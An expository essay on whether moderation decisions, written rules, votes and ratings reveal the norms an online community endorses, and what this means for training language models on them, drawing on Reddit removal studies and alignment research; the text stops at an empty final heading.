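# Moderation decisions and community rules as evidence of what an online community endorses

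## Norms, rules and the records that communities leave

The norms of an online community are the standards of conduct that its members follow or expect of one another. Researchers can look for these norms in members' posts, which show how people in the community talk. They can also look at how members and moderators judge what others have posted when they vote, file reports, write rules, rate contributions and take comments down. These judgments about other people's contributions are second-order judgments.

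Social scientists have used second-order judgments to work out what a community approves of, and developers have begun to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on them. These judgments are useful because posts alone can mislead. A forum full of insults may belong to people who dislike insults but are slow to remove them, and a model trained only on the posts would pick up the insults. Whether the judgments are a sound guide depends on who made them and under what conditions. Assessing this requires a few terms from the study of norms and some idea of how a moderated forum runs day to day.

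### Doing, approving and endorsing

In ordinary speech, "norm" covers both what people do and what they think people should do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated these meanings in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A descriptive norm is what people in a community usually do, while an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The psychologists pointed out that the two are easy to confuse because approved conduct is often also typical.

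Speeding on American freeways shows that a behaviour can be common even when people expect others to disapprove of it. In the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) analysed answers from 2,699 licensed drivers, of whom 48% reported driving 15 miles an hour over a freeway limit at least once in the previous thirty days. About 91% thought that other drivers in their neighbourhood went too fast on freeways at least sometimes, but 83% believed that the people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 miles an hour over the limit. Traffic recordings alone would show the speeding but not this expected disapproval.

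A habit can even spread among people who disapprove of it. In a hospital car park, Cialdini and colleagues tucked a handbill under each car's windscreen wiper and watched whether returning drivers dropped it. When the researchers had littered the floor beforehand, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in the driver's sight, the figures were 54% and 6%. Society's general disapproval of littering was the same in every condition. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected how much people littered. If newcomers to a forum take their cue from existing threads, as these drivers did from the floor, rudeness could become typical there even if most members disliked it.

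The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a finer distinction, drawn by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Neither is the same as a personal normative belief, which is what someone privately thinks people ought to do. Beliefs about others can be wrong. In a 1972 study the encyclopedia cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can keep a standard in place in a group where few people want it, and it complicates the traffic survey too, since drivers reported what they believed others would think.

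Private beliefs are closer to what someone needs to guide an AI system by a community's standards. An endorsed norm is a standard that a community's members would support once they had seen it and how it works in practice. The second condition matters because people can share a standard and still reject a particular way of enforcing it. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 90% of drivers expected people important to them to disapprove of driving 10 miles an hour over the limit on a residential street, but only 47% supported cameras that would automatically ticket drivers who exceeded the limit there by more than 10 miles an hour.

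### How a subreddit is governed

Most research on moderation records is about Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Anyone can create a subreddit on almost any subject, and volunteer moderators run it. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* for the third quarter of 2023, filed under a California law, describes moderators as the users who "create and maintain these communities" and who set and enforce the local rules. Reddit does not require members to elect moderators.

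A Reddit comment normally appears as soon as its author posts it. Other members can vote it up or down, which affects how prominently it is displayed. They can also report it to the moderators but cannot remove it themselves. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) describes this limit on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. AutoModerator, Reddit's configurable bot, checks posts and comments against patterns that the moderators have set, such as a list of offensive words or unwanted websites. It can remove matching items or flag them for a person to review.

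Flagged items collect in a moderation queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use the queue, lists user reports, AutoModerator and Reddit's own filters as the sources of these items. A moderator who opens an item either approves it, so it stays, or removes it. Moderators can also act directly in a thread without using the queue.

When moderators remove a comment, readers see "[removed]" in place of the text, but when the author deletes it, they see "[deleted]". This difference allowed Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, to collect moderated comments without moderator access. They saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones had been replaced by "[removed]". Moderators can still read what they have removed, and a moderation log, usually private, records every action that they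 and their bots take. On r/ChangeMyView, the moderator usually replies with the reason for the removal and how to appeal, and a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban for the author.

An approval in the moderation log is evidence that a moderator looked at a comment and let it stand. A comment that nobody flagged also stays up, quite possibly without any moderator having read it, and someone who can't see the log can't tell it from an approved one.

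Written rules are a separate record. In its content policy, Reddit describes a community's culture as shaped jointly by explicit rules, which moderators enforce, and by members' votes and discussion. Rules and enforcement are only loosely connected. Chandrasekharan and colleagues observe that moderators sometimes enforce a norm behind the scenes and only later make it a public rule. Srinivasan and colleagues treat community rules as a form of injunctive norm. That is reasonable as long as members share the disapproval the rules express, but the text of a rule cannot establish whether they do.

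Reddit's employees, the "admins", rank above the moderators and enforce rules for the whole site. They can warn users, suspend them for three or seven days or ban them permanently, and they can restrict or ban an entire community. They also expect moderators to follow a Moderator Code of Conduct, which Reddit summarised in its California filing for the first half of 2024. Some of what moderators remove therefore reflects company policy, whether or not the community's members agree with it. The "[removed]" marker does not distinguish these removals from others, because it appears whether an admin, a volunteer moderator or a bot took the comment down. By Reddit's count, automated systems handled 68.6% of moderators' removals in the second half of 2025.

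Moderation tools are also changing. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Moderators still write the rules and choose whether the tool removes suspected violations automatically or sends them to the queue, as Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) explains. Reddit intends Rules Hub and two other tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Future removal records may contain one language model's reading of a rule, which matters to anyone planning to train another model on them.

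In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if enough people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings rate it as helpful.

### How a language model learns from text and from judgments

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over an enormous body of writing, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller body of text that developers have chosen for a purpose. If they choose every comment from one subreddit, the model learns a descriptive norm, meaning that it writes what people there typically write.

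Judgments enter by another route. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The mark is an alignment signal, meaning data that tells a model in training which outputs are better. Developers often use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, r. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

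P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

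Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start and puts the following quantity in place of r in the formula:

β × log(probability of the response under the model in training / its probability under the frozen copy)

Here β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities in the starting model.

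Neither method takes into account why someone preferred a response. A developer could build pairs from a subreddit by matching a comment that stayed up with one that a moderator removed, or by matching a comment that got many votes with one that got few. The training calculation would be the same in both cases, but the resulting models might behave quite differently.

### One thread in five records

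An invented example shows how far the records can diverge. On a bicycle repair subreddit, a beginner posts a photo of a cracked steel frame and asks whether it is safe to ride. The post gets five comments, some of which are removed. Researchers later show all five to a sample of members and ask whether each should have stayed up.

| Comment | How typical | Votes | Moderation | Written rule against it | Members who would keep it |
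|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People ask this every day. Use the search bar." | Very common | +40 | A moderator removed it | Yes: be kind to beginners | 20% |
| "Sounds like the bike needs a break." | Very common | +210 | Still up | Yes: serious answers only | 55% |
| Careful advice, with a link to the writer's own repair video | Rare | +1 | AutoModerator removed it at once | Yes: no self-promotion | 85% |
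| "Fill the crack with glue and ride it." | Rare | +6 | Still up; nobody reported it | No | 10% |
| "The moderators deleted my question about this last week." | Rare | +35 | A moderator removed it | No | 75% |

The search-bar reply follows the same pattern as the freeway example. It is common and even attracts votes, but it breaks the rule, the moderator removed it, and most surveyed members oppose it. A model fine-tuned on the thread's text would learn to brush beginners off, and so would one trained on the votes. The removal is better evidence here of what the community endorses. The vote total doesn't show why people voted for the reply. Some voters may have been visitors from elsewhere on the site, or tired regulars who would reconsider if asked directly.

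The written rule against the joke is misleading because moderators leave such jokes alone. A model that took the rules literally would follow a ban that has lapsed in practice. The survey doesn't show what the community endorses either, since a 55% to 45% split indicates a divided community. There may be no endorsed norm about such jokes, and a preference pair that marked the joke as simply good or bad would hide that.

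AutoModerator removed the repair advice because the link matched a pattern. Members who would keep the comment reject this use of the rule against self-promotion, but most of them might well support the rule in general. The score of +1 is not evidence of their opinion, because Reddit comments start at +1 and hardly anyone saw this one.

The dangerous advice about glue is still on the public page. Anyone building a dataset who treated every surviving comment as accepted would count it as a good answer with six votes in its favour. But no moderator ever reviewed it, because no member reported it and no filter pattern matched it. The lack of an approval would be visible in the moderation log but not on the public page.

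Finally, the complaint about moderators breaks no rule, and three quarters of the surveyed members would leave it up. Its removal reflects one moderator's preference. A model trained on enough removals like this would learn to avoid criticising moderators, and might be mistaken for one that had learned the community's norms.

Surveys come closest to measuring what members endorse, but researchers also shape the results by choosing the question and the sample. The members who answer may be more enthusiastic or more aggrieved than those who don't.

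So there are three questions to ask about every record of this sort. The first is what it measures, which could be a habit, a passing reaction, a match with a pattern or a considered opinion. The second is what it leaves out, such as comments that nobody reviewed or members who never vote. The third is who produced it. The records of the bicycle thread came from a crowd of anonymous voters, two or three volunteers, a bot that one of the volunteers configured, and whoever replied to the survey.

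## Why judgments about posts might be a better guide than posts

Anyone who treats removals, rules, votes and ratings as better evidence of a community's norms than its posts relies on an argument with four premises:

1. A community's posts show who speaks there and what is common there. They do not show which of those posts the members approve of.
2. When people remove a post, write a rule, vote or give a rating, they express approval or disapproval of a kind of contribution.
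3. The people who make these judgments act on behalf of the members, in the sense that most members would support the judgments on seeing them and the reasons for them.
4. Someone who has the judgments and the posts they concern can recover the standard behind them well enough to apply it to a new post.

If all four are true, a model trained on the judgments should come closer to the norms the community endorses than a model trained on its posts. This is only a comparison, so the judges need not be right every time. But even if posts are a poor guide, it takes separate evidence to show that removals are reliable.

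### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Most members of most online communities read without posting. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) cites earlier research showing this, and its own survey is consistent with it. The survey's participants called themselves active members of political subreddits and could pick out genuine post titles from those subreddits in a quiz, yet on average they put themselves at 2.53 on a five-point scale from mostly reading to mostly posting.

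A few talkative members can supply much of a forum's text. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 members write twenty comments a week each and the other 950 write one each. Those 50 are 5% of the members but write 51% of the comments. Site design can make this worse. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that small groups of extreme users can dominate systems built to maximise engagement, because they are willing to engage more than the moderate majority.

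This matters mainly if quiet members hold different views from talkative ones, rather than just having less time. Zhao and her co-authors tested whether a "spiral of silence" keeps members quiet. According to this theory, people who think they are in a minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look rarer still and silences more people.

The researchers had GPT-4 propose contentious topics for r/politics and r/worldnews, with two opposing viewpoints on each. They did not take topics from existing threads because people might have been avoiding the ones that mattered. Active members weeded out irrelevant topics, and eleven went into the survey, including abortion rights, affirmative action and the role of NATO. Participants chose the viewpoint they agreed with and estimated whether most of the subreddit agreed too. They then imagined a thread where nobody had raised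 that viewpoint yet, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to raise it from their main account. The final analysis used 439 responses from 58 people across twelve subreddits.

When participants thought they were in the minority, only 27.9% of responses were above the midpoint of the scale, which leaves 72.1% of minority views unsaid. When they thought the majority agreed with them, about half of responses were above the midpoint (the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%). After the researchers adjusted for posting habits, strength of agreement and demographics, participants scored 0.76 points lower on the seven-point scale when they believed they were in the minority.

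Only 20 to 25 percentage points of the 72.1% are associated with feeling outnumbered, because people would also leave about half of majority views unsaid. The answers are also predictions about an imagined thread, from a small sample. The survey is still useful for the first premise because the researchers dropped every response in which the participant thought members should not be able to post the viewpoint. Every remaining viewpoint was therefore one that somebody in the community held and considered fit to post. The absence of such a view from the threads is no evidence that members disapprove of it.

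On r/politics, where every post must link to a news article, the researchers also compared the political leaning of the links with that of the members. Liberal-leaning outlets accounted for 74.4% of the links they could classify, while 58.6% of the active members they surveyed described themselves as liberal. The comparison is rough, because people may link to outlets whose leaning they don't share, and only 59.1% of the 50,000 posts linked to an outlet with a rating. Both findings concern political opinions. The speeding and littering studies are better evidence for the separate claim that people also behave in ways they disapprove of.

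### What attention rewards

Ranking algorithms determine which posts people see, and authors may learn to write what ranks highly. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

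The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The recent tweets serve as a baseline for what the algorithm adds, because they reflect the user's own choice of whom to follow. Participants read both sets in random order, judged the tone of each tweet and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

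The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the baseline's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their timeline.

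Across all tweets, however, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement and stated preference differed on politics but roughly matched elsewhere, so they may not differ much on a bicycle repair forum.

Milli and her colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by their answers to the survey question. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The algorithm had so few tweets to choose from that it had little chance to find civil ones from opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely removed the problem. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking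 by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Considered judgments can therefore be a better guide than reflexes and still be biased.

### Preferences as evidence of a standard

Economists call what they infer from people's choices "revealed preferences", and AI researchers have borrowed the idea. In a common model, the probability that someone chooses option c is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. With two options and β equal to 1, this becomes the reward-model formula, with U in place of r.

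Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not take the U recovered in this way as their target. Behaviour does not determine U, because the same choices could come from a person pursuing what they value or from one perversely avoiding it, and preferring the simpler explanation does not settle which. Preferences are also not fundamental, since people construct them from values, reasons and social norms, and adapt them to what their circumstances allow, even when those circumstances are oppressive.

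Their argument comes closest to moderation when they describe what raters do. Someone hired to compare two chatbot answers is usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, according to instructions, rather than reporting which they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors call this a goodness-of-a-kind judgment. They conclude that developers have in effect been training models towards the standards of an assistant's role, while describing the work as matching human preferences. In their view, the proper target is those standards, for which preferences are evidence, and everyone with a stake in the system should take part in negotiating them.

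A removal looks like a judgment of the same type. A moderator can laugh at a joke and still remove it because it doesn't belong in the community. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms through such reactions. It uses "sanction" for any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. It counts a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning across a large group of strangers encourages it or discourages its opposite.

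This makes the second premise nearly true by definition for removals and downvotes, but a norm requires more than a single sanction. "Conventional" means that people repeat the pattern because of precedent. In the bicycle thread, the moderator sanctioned a complaint about moderators by deleting it, but one deletion doesn't establish such a pattern.

Votes are less clear evidence of what members endorse. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they shared with the majority and 65.4% of those they held in the minority, although they agreed with both kinds and votes are anonymous. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the adjustments for habits and demographics. The researchers suggest that some people use an upvote to mark a comment as worth the community's time. If so, votes partly record what members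 think other members want. Votes still capture some views that posts miss, since participants said they would upvote 53.3% of the minority viewpoints they would not post.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes the move from preferences to roles, pointing out that the norms of a role can also produce incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good either. A good adviser, for example, should be both frank and kind, but the role may not settle which to choose when the two conflict. The paper also expects preference data to remain important because there is so much of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this, since they keep preferences as evidence and their ideal assistant recognises a hard choice and leaves it to the person who has to make it. Hard choices are a bigger problem for moderation records, because every comment ends up either visible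 or removed, even one that divides the members, like the joke in the bicycle thread.

### Acting for the members

Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues argue that a standard gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it affects. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up their view and asks developers to ground each model's standards in deliberation among stakeholders. A moderation log records enforcement, which can happen without such deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues add that, before aligning AI with standards we would collectively endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

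Moderators could act for members by deciding each case as most members would, or as a referee acts for players, who accept the referee's right to make calls they dislike. Leibo and colleagues favour something like the referee. In their view, people in a working society disagree about fundamental values and live together through shared ways of settling conflict, so they need not have a common objective to discover. Members might then endorse a moderator's authority while disagreeing with many removals. A model trained on the removals would learn how the community settles disputes, which may differ from what its members think. Researchers can separate the two only by asking members about particular decisions, as they have done on r/ChangeMyView.

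Disagreeing with the majority does not always make someone a worse judge. Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by the harm, who also tend to know more about it. A moderator who has read hundreds of harassment reports may likewise recognise a pattern that an occasional visitor would miss. That experience is a reason to trust the moderator's judgment, but it does not show that members would share it.

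### Recovering the standard

Even if the judges speak for the members, a model must still work out the standard from examples. Some norms are explicit, and people can state them as rules. Leibo and his co-authors call a norm implicit when people agree about instances but cannot put the standard into words, as with how close to stand to someone in conversation. Implicit norms are a good reason to learn from cases, but there is no written rule to check what the model has learned against. If moderators have removed ten comments that each contain an insult and a political slogan, the removals fit a rule against insults, a rule against slogans and a rule against the combination.

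*NormGym* (2026) tests a related skill. AI agents join a simulated community and must complete a task while working out norms nobody has told them about. In layouts they had already seen, Opus 5 did both in 55.3% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%, although the underlying tasks were fairly easy for them.

The researchers also tested whether successful agents were merely copying their neighbours. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and made all the other agents also do something irrelevant that nobody enforced. Simple imitation did not seem to explain the model's success, although the irrelevant behaviour could still interfere. So models have some ability to tell an injunctive norm from a descriptive one. However, these agents learned by taking part, and a model trained on an old moderation log cannot post a borderline comment to see what happens.

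*Reading the Room* (2026) argues that current training methods fit individuals, or aggregates of individuals, and so miss group dynamics. A reward model trained on vote totals fits such an aggregate. A community's standards may also change after a model has learned them, and an archive of removals from 2018 can't show later changes. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems need to follow a society's shared judgments as they change, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

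### Removals mark a minimum

A comment may survive moderation without being good. On a forum for bereaved parents, moderators would probably let the reply "ok" stand, but few people would choose it as an example of how to answer. Pairing surviving comments with removed ones doesn't show which of two surviving comments is better, so a model that learned only from removals could become inoffensive and useless.

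The minimum is still worth learning. Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues count it as an advantage of norms that an AI system need only comply with a limited set of constraints, instead of inferring a vast number of preferences. A developer could use removals to set the constraint and take the goal from elsewhere:

choose the response y with the highest q(y), among responses for which p(y) ≤ t

Here q(y) is a measure of quality, p(y) is the estimated chance that moderators would remove the response, and t is the highest chance the developer will accept. Votes or ratings could be used to estimate q. Removals are therefore not a complete account of what a community values, as the objection holds, but a developer can still use them to exclude responses whose estimated chance of removal is above t.

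### Posts have already passed the moderators

The text on a public forum is what remains after moderation. In the twelve subreddits that Zhao and her co-authors studied, moderators removed between 16.0% of submissions (r/conspiracy) and 41.5% (r/ChangeMyView) in 2022 and 2023, with a median of 31.9%. A model trained on the remaining posts learns something from those decisions, even though its training data contains no removed posts.

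Moderation may also affect what people write. In the same survey, the gap between participants' willingness to post majority views and their willingness to post minority views was 0.31 points wider for each standard deviation increase in the removal rate. The researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that moderation makes people feel safe. The result is correlational, and it lost statistical significance when they treated the seven-point scale as ordered categories. If it holds, the surviving posts reflect both the moderators' standard and members' guesses about that standard.

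Surviving posts do carry part of the signal, then, but they mix it with something else. How often a kind of comment appears on the page depends on two quantities:

number visible = number written × share that moderators leave up

Suppose members write 1,000 sneering replies and 50 careful ones, and moderators remove 600 of the sneers and none of the careful replies. A model trained on the remaining 400 sneers and 50 careful replies would learn to sneer eight times as often as it answered with care, even though moderators had rejected most of the sneers. The removal record shows the share of each kind that moderators left up, which is 40% for sneers and 100% for careful replies.

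Readers also can't tell from visible text why something is missing. Moderators may have removed it, members may have kept it to themselves, or nobody may have thought of it. Still, the objection sets a fair standard for experiments. Researchers who want to show that judgments add something should compare them with moderated posts. Models that researchers have already trained on accepted posts offer a way to see how much of the signal survives in those posts.

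### When a community endorses harm

All four premises could hold for a forum that exists to harass people. Its moderators might remove every defence of the targets, with the members' support. A model that accurately learned the forum's standard would then be good at harassment.

Supporters of norms as a target concede that norms can be morally wrong. Leibo and his colleagues write that what is appropriate does not neatly match what is morally good, and give slavery as an example of a practice people once considered appropriate. Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive. They propose fair negotiation as a remedy, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that it is enough, because if the parties hold harmful values, a fair procedure may simply legitimize those values.

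Kazeev and Phan support this with UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that the practice is far more widespread than the belief in its necessity. A model that learned from people's judgments might therefore do better here than one that learned from their behaviour. It would not do better everywhere, since in some countries most adults hold the belief.

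Kazeev and Phan propose fixed minimum standards that apply whatever communities decide. They argue that an AI system should aim at competence, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only when it meets those standards. They respond to the charge that the standards are themselves a product of Western thought by saying that any defence comes from some tradition, but that each standard is judged against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably.

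This would stop a model from learning to lie or take bribes because a community approves. It deals less directly with cruelty. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the case against endorsing it has to come from evidence that it harms children. A forum that mocks grieving people with accurate, lawful remarks might break none of the three constraints. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful output should remain, so the floor relies on a further judgment about harm.

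Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues' answer depends on who takes part in the negotiation. They want standards that developers can justify to every stakeholder, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, and the people a forum harasses are stakeholders even if they have never joined it. The forum's standard fails that test, however strongly its members support it. A developer could not apply the test using the moderation log alone, because the people harassed had no say in the decisions it records.

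## Norms inferred from removed Reddit comments

Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected removed comments between May 2016 and March 2017 and used them to examine which standards moderators enforce across Reddit and which belong to a few communities. Researchers were still training models on the same comments in 2025.

### Recovering 2.8 million comments

To save comments before moderators could remove them, the researchers used Reddit's streaming interface to collect new comments from r/all, a feed that covers most public subreddits. A day later they requested each comment again by its ID and took the original text of the removed ones from their own log.

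The researchers started with 4,605,947 removed comments, many of which were poor evidence of a norm. They discarded 101,502 written by AutoModerator, which were notices explaining why it had removed something. They discarded another 1,051,623 that replied to a removed comment, because moderators often remove every reply beneath an offending comment, including harmless ones. They then kept only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 remaining removals. That left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, contributed the most (184,168).

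Selecting subreddits by their number of removals favours large communities and strict moderators. It would exclude a small forum whose members rarely break the rules or whose moderators rarely enforce them.

### Predicting what other subreddits would remove

The researchers trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict its moderators' decisions, so that they could estimate whether the moderators of r/nba would also have removed a comment that appeared on r/science. Comparing the two subreddits' removals directly would mostly have shown that one community discusses science and the other basketball.

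Each classifier learned from the comments one subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number of randomly chosen comments that were still up after a day. The software, fastText, turns each word and short sequence of words into a list of numbers and averages the lists. Its input did not include the rest of the thread.

On comments held back for testing, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had really removed, with recall, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged:

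F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 71.4% is modest when half the comments were removed by moderators, because flagging every comment would give an F1 of 67%, from 50% precision and 100% recall.

The researchers then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments, as if someone had posted each comment in every subreddit. So a finding that 96 subreddits would remove a comment means that moderators in one subreddit removed it and the classifiers predicted that the others would.

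Next, an algorithm grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. It produced six clusters of between 3 and 43 subreddits, plus four subreddits that each stood alone. The researchers used these groups to define norms at three scales. Macro norms apply almost everywhere, and the researchers looked for them in comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers flagged. Meso norms belong to a cluster. To find them, the researchers ranked comments by the following ratio and kept the top 1%:

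share of classifiers inside the cluster that flag the comment / share of classifiers outside it that do

If five of the six classifiers in a cluster flag a comment and only 10 of the other 94 do, the ratio is 83% to 11%, or about 8. The same calculation for a single subreddit outside any cluster gives its micro norms.

Finally, a topic model, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, divided each group's comments into ten topics. Three annotators read ten typical comments from each topic, independently noted which norm the comments seemed to break, and then resolved their disagreements. They could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

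### Norms at three scales

| Scale | Norms found | Examples of comments that break them |
|---|---|---|
| Macro: almost all 100 subreddits | 8 | Personal attacks; racist or homophobic hate speech; misogynistic slurs; links to pornography; abuse or criticism of moderators |
| Meso: a cluster of subreddits | 21 | Nothing but thanks; jokes, in a cluster that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians; personal anecdotes; links to illegal live streams |
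| Micro: a single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience; film and television references on r/AskReddit; arguing with the author of a post on r/creepyPMs |

The other three macro norms prohibit attacking Reddit or particular subreddits, telling people they are too sensitive, and posting opposing views about Donald Trump. The last depends on the subreddit, since moderators of pro-Trump and anti-Trump forums remove different views. The comments also date from the months around the 2016 presidential election. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that moderators removed such comments because they derailed discussion, not because everyone found them abhorrent.

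The norms against slurs and personal attacks are the most convincing, because the offence is usually visible in the comment itself. They also don't depend on exactly how many classifiers must agree. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, a follow-up that publicly released the removed comments, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) required agreement from only 85 classifiers and found practically the same eight norms. They also used the topic model to label more than 40,000 comments with the macro norm each had probably broken, so a developer who trains on these labels is partly training on the model's groupings.

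Some meso norms are surprising but plausible. Moderators in two clusters seem to remove comments that only say thank you. Similarly, *Norm violation in online communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2020) reports that moderators on the programming site Stack Overflow usually remove thanks and apologies because they distract readers looking for technical answers. A model that learned politeness from ordinary conversation would wrongly expect these communities to welcome such comments, and evidence from removals could correct that error.

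Other meso norms are harder to believe. The study lists "excessive hedging" as a violation in a cluster of 43 subreddits that includes r/nba, r/depression and r/The_Donald. Its example is a comment telling someone that their interpretation isn't necessarily what other people meant. It seems unlikely that so many unrelated communities object to cautious wording. Hedged replies may be common in arguments, and moderators may have removed these for something else in the conversation.

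The study also finds norms against hostility to Muslims and immigrants in only one cluster, made up of r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. This doesn't show that the other 97 subreddits tolerate such hostility, because a comment counts as violating a meso norm only if most classifiers outside the cluster don't flag it. The example for this norm contains no slur and complains that "the country has to import rubbish from other countries". Moderators elsewhere might well remove this comment even though their subreddits' classifiers, which work from words and short phrases, would miss it.

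### Comments that moderators never reviewed

Crossmod, the first tool built on these data, combines the subreddit classifiers to flag comments for moderators. Its designers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits, then tested it on simulated live conversations from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers each. *Crossmod* (2019) reports that the tool was 86% accurate at detecting comments that moderators would remove. The four moderators who reviewed its output said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, but 98.3% of these were still online.

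The last figure may be too high an estimate of how much moderators miss, because the comments came from existing threads where some of the worst had already been removed. But it shows that moderators' past decisions are an incomplete record of their standards. A later system, *MoMoE* (2025), also combines what models learn from different communities, and adds explanations for the moderators who make the final decision.

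In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how much moderators miss across 97 of the original 100 subreddits. They trained new classifiers on the removed comments and ran them on comments that were still online. If at least 80 of the 97 classifiers flagged a comment, it became a candidate for human review. Paid annotators judged a sample of these against the eight macro norms, and the researchers used the results to estimate totals for all the subreddits.

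By this estimate, moderators removed 4.86% of the comments that broke a macro norm in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. The annotators were outsiders who read each comment in isolation, and some communities permit things that others forbid. But violations also stayed up outside the communities with looser standards. When the researchers left out political and adult subreddits, 5.26% of the unremoved comments from 2016–17 broke a macro norm.

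Moderators missed most violations, but violations made up only 6.25% of all surviving comments in 2016–17, so a random sample of survivors used to train a classifier contains few violations. However, most survivors are too easy to tell apart from removed comments.

*On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) studied 49 subreddits with public moderation logs, which record approvals as well as removals. Approved comments resembled removed ones in their toxicity, anger and swearing, while comments that nobody had reviewed were mostly bland. Classifiers trained to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones did so with a median accuracy of 74%. Their accuracy fell to 58% when separating removed comments from approved ones, and they would have removed more than half of the comments that moderators had approved.

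Samory used simple classifiers based on word counts, and better models might narrow the gap. Training on approvals raised accuracy on the harder task to 66%. Still, high accuracy at telling removed comments from surviving ones is weak evidence that a model can correctly classify the borderline cases moderators face.

### Scoring phrases

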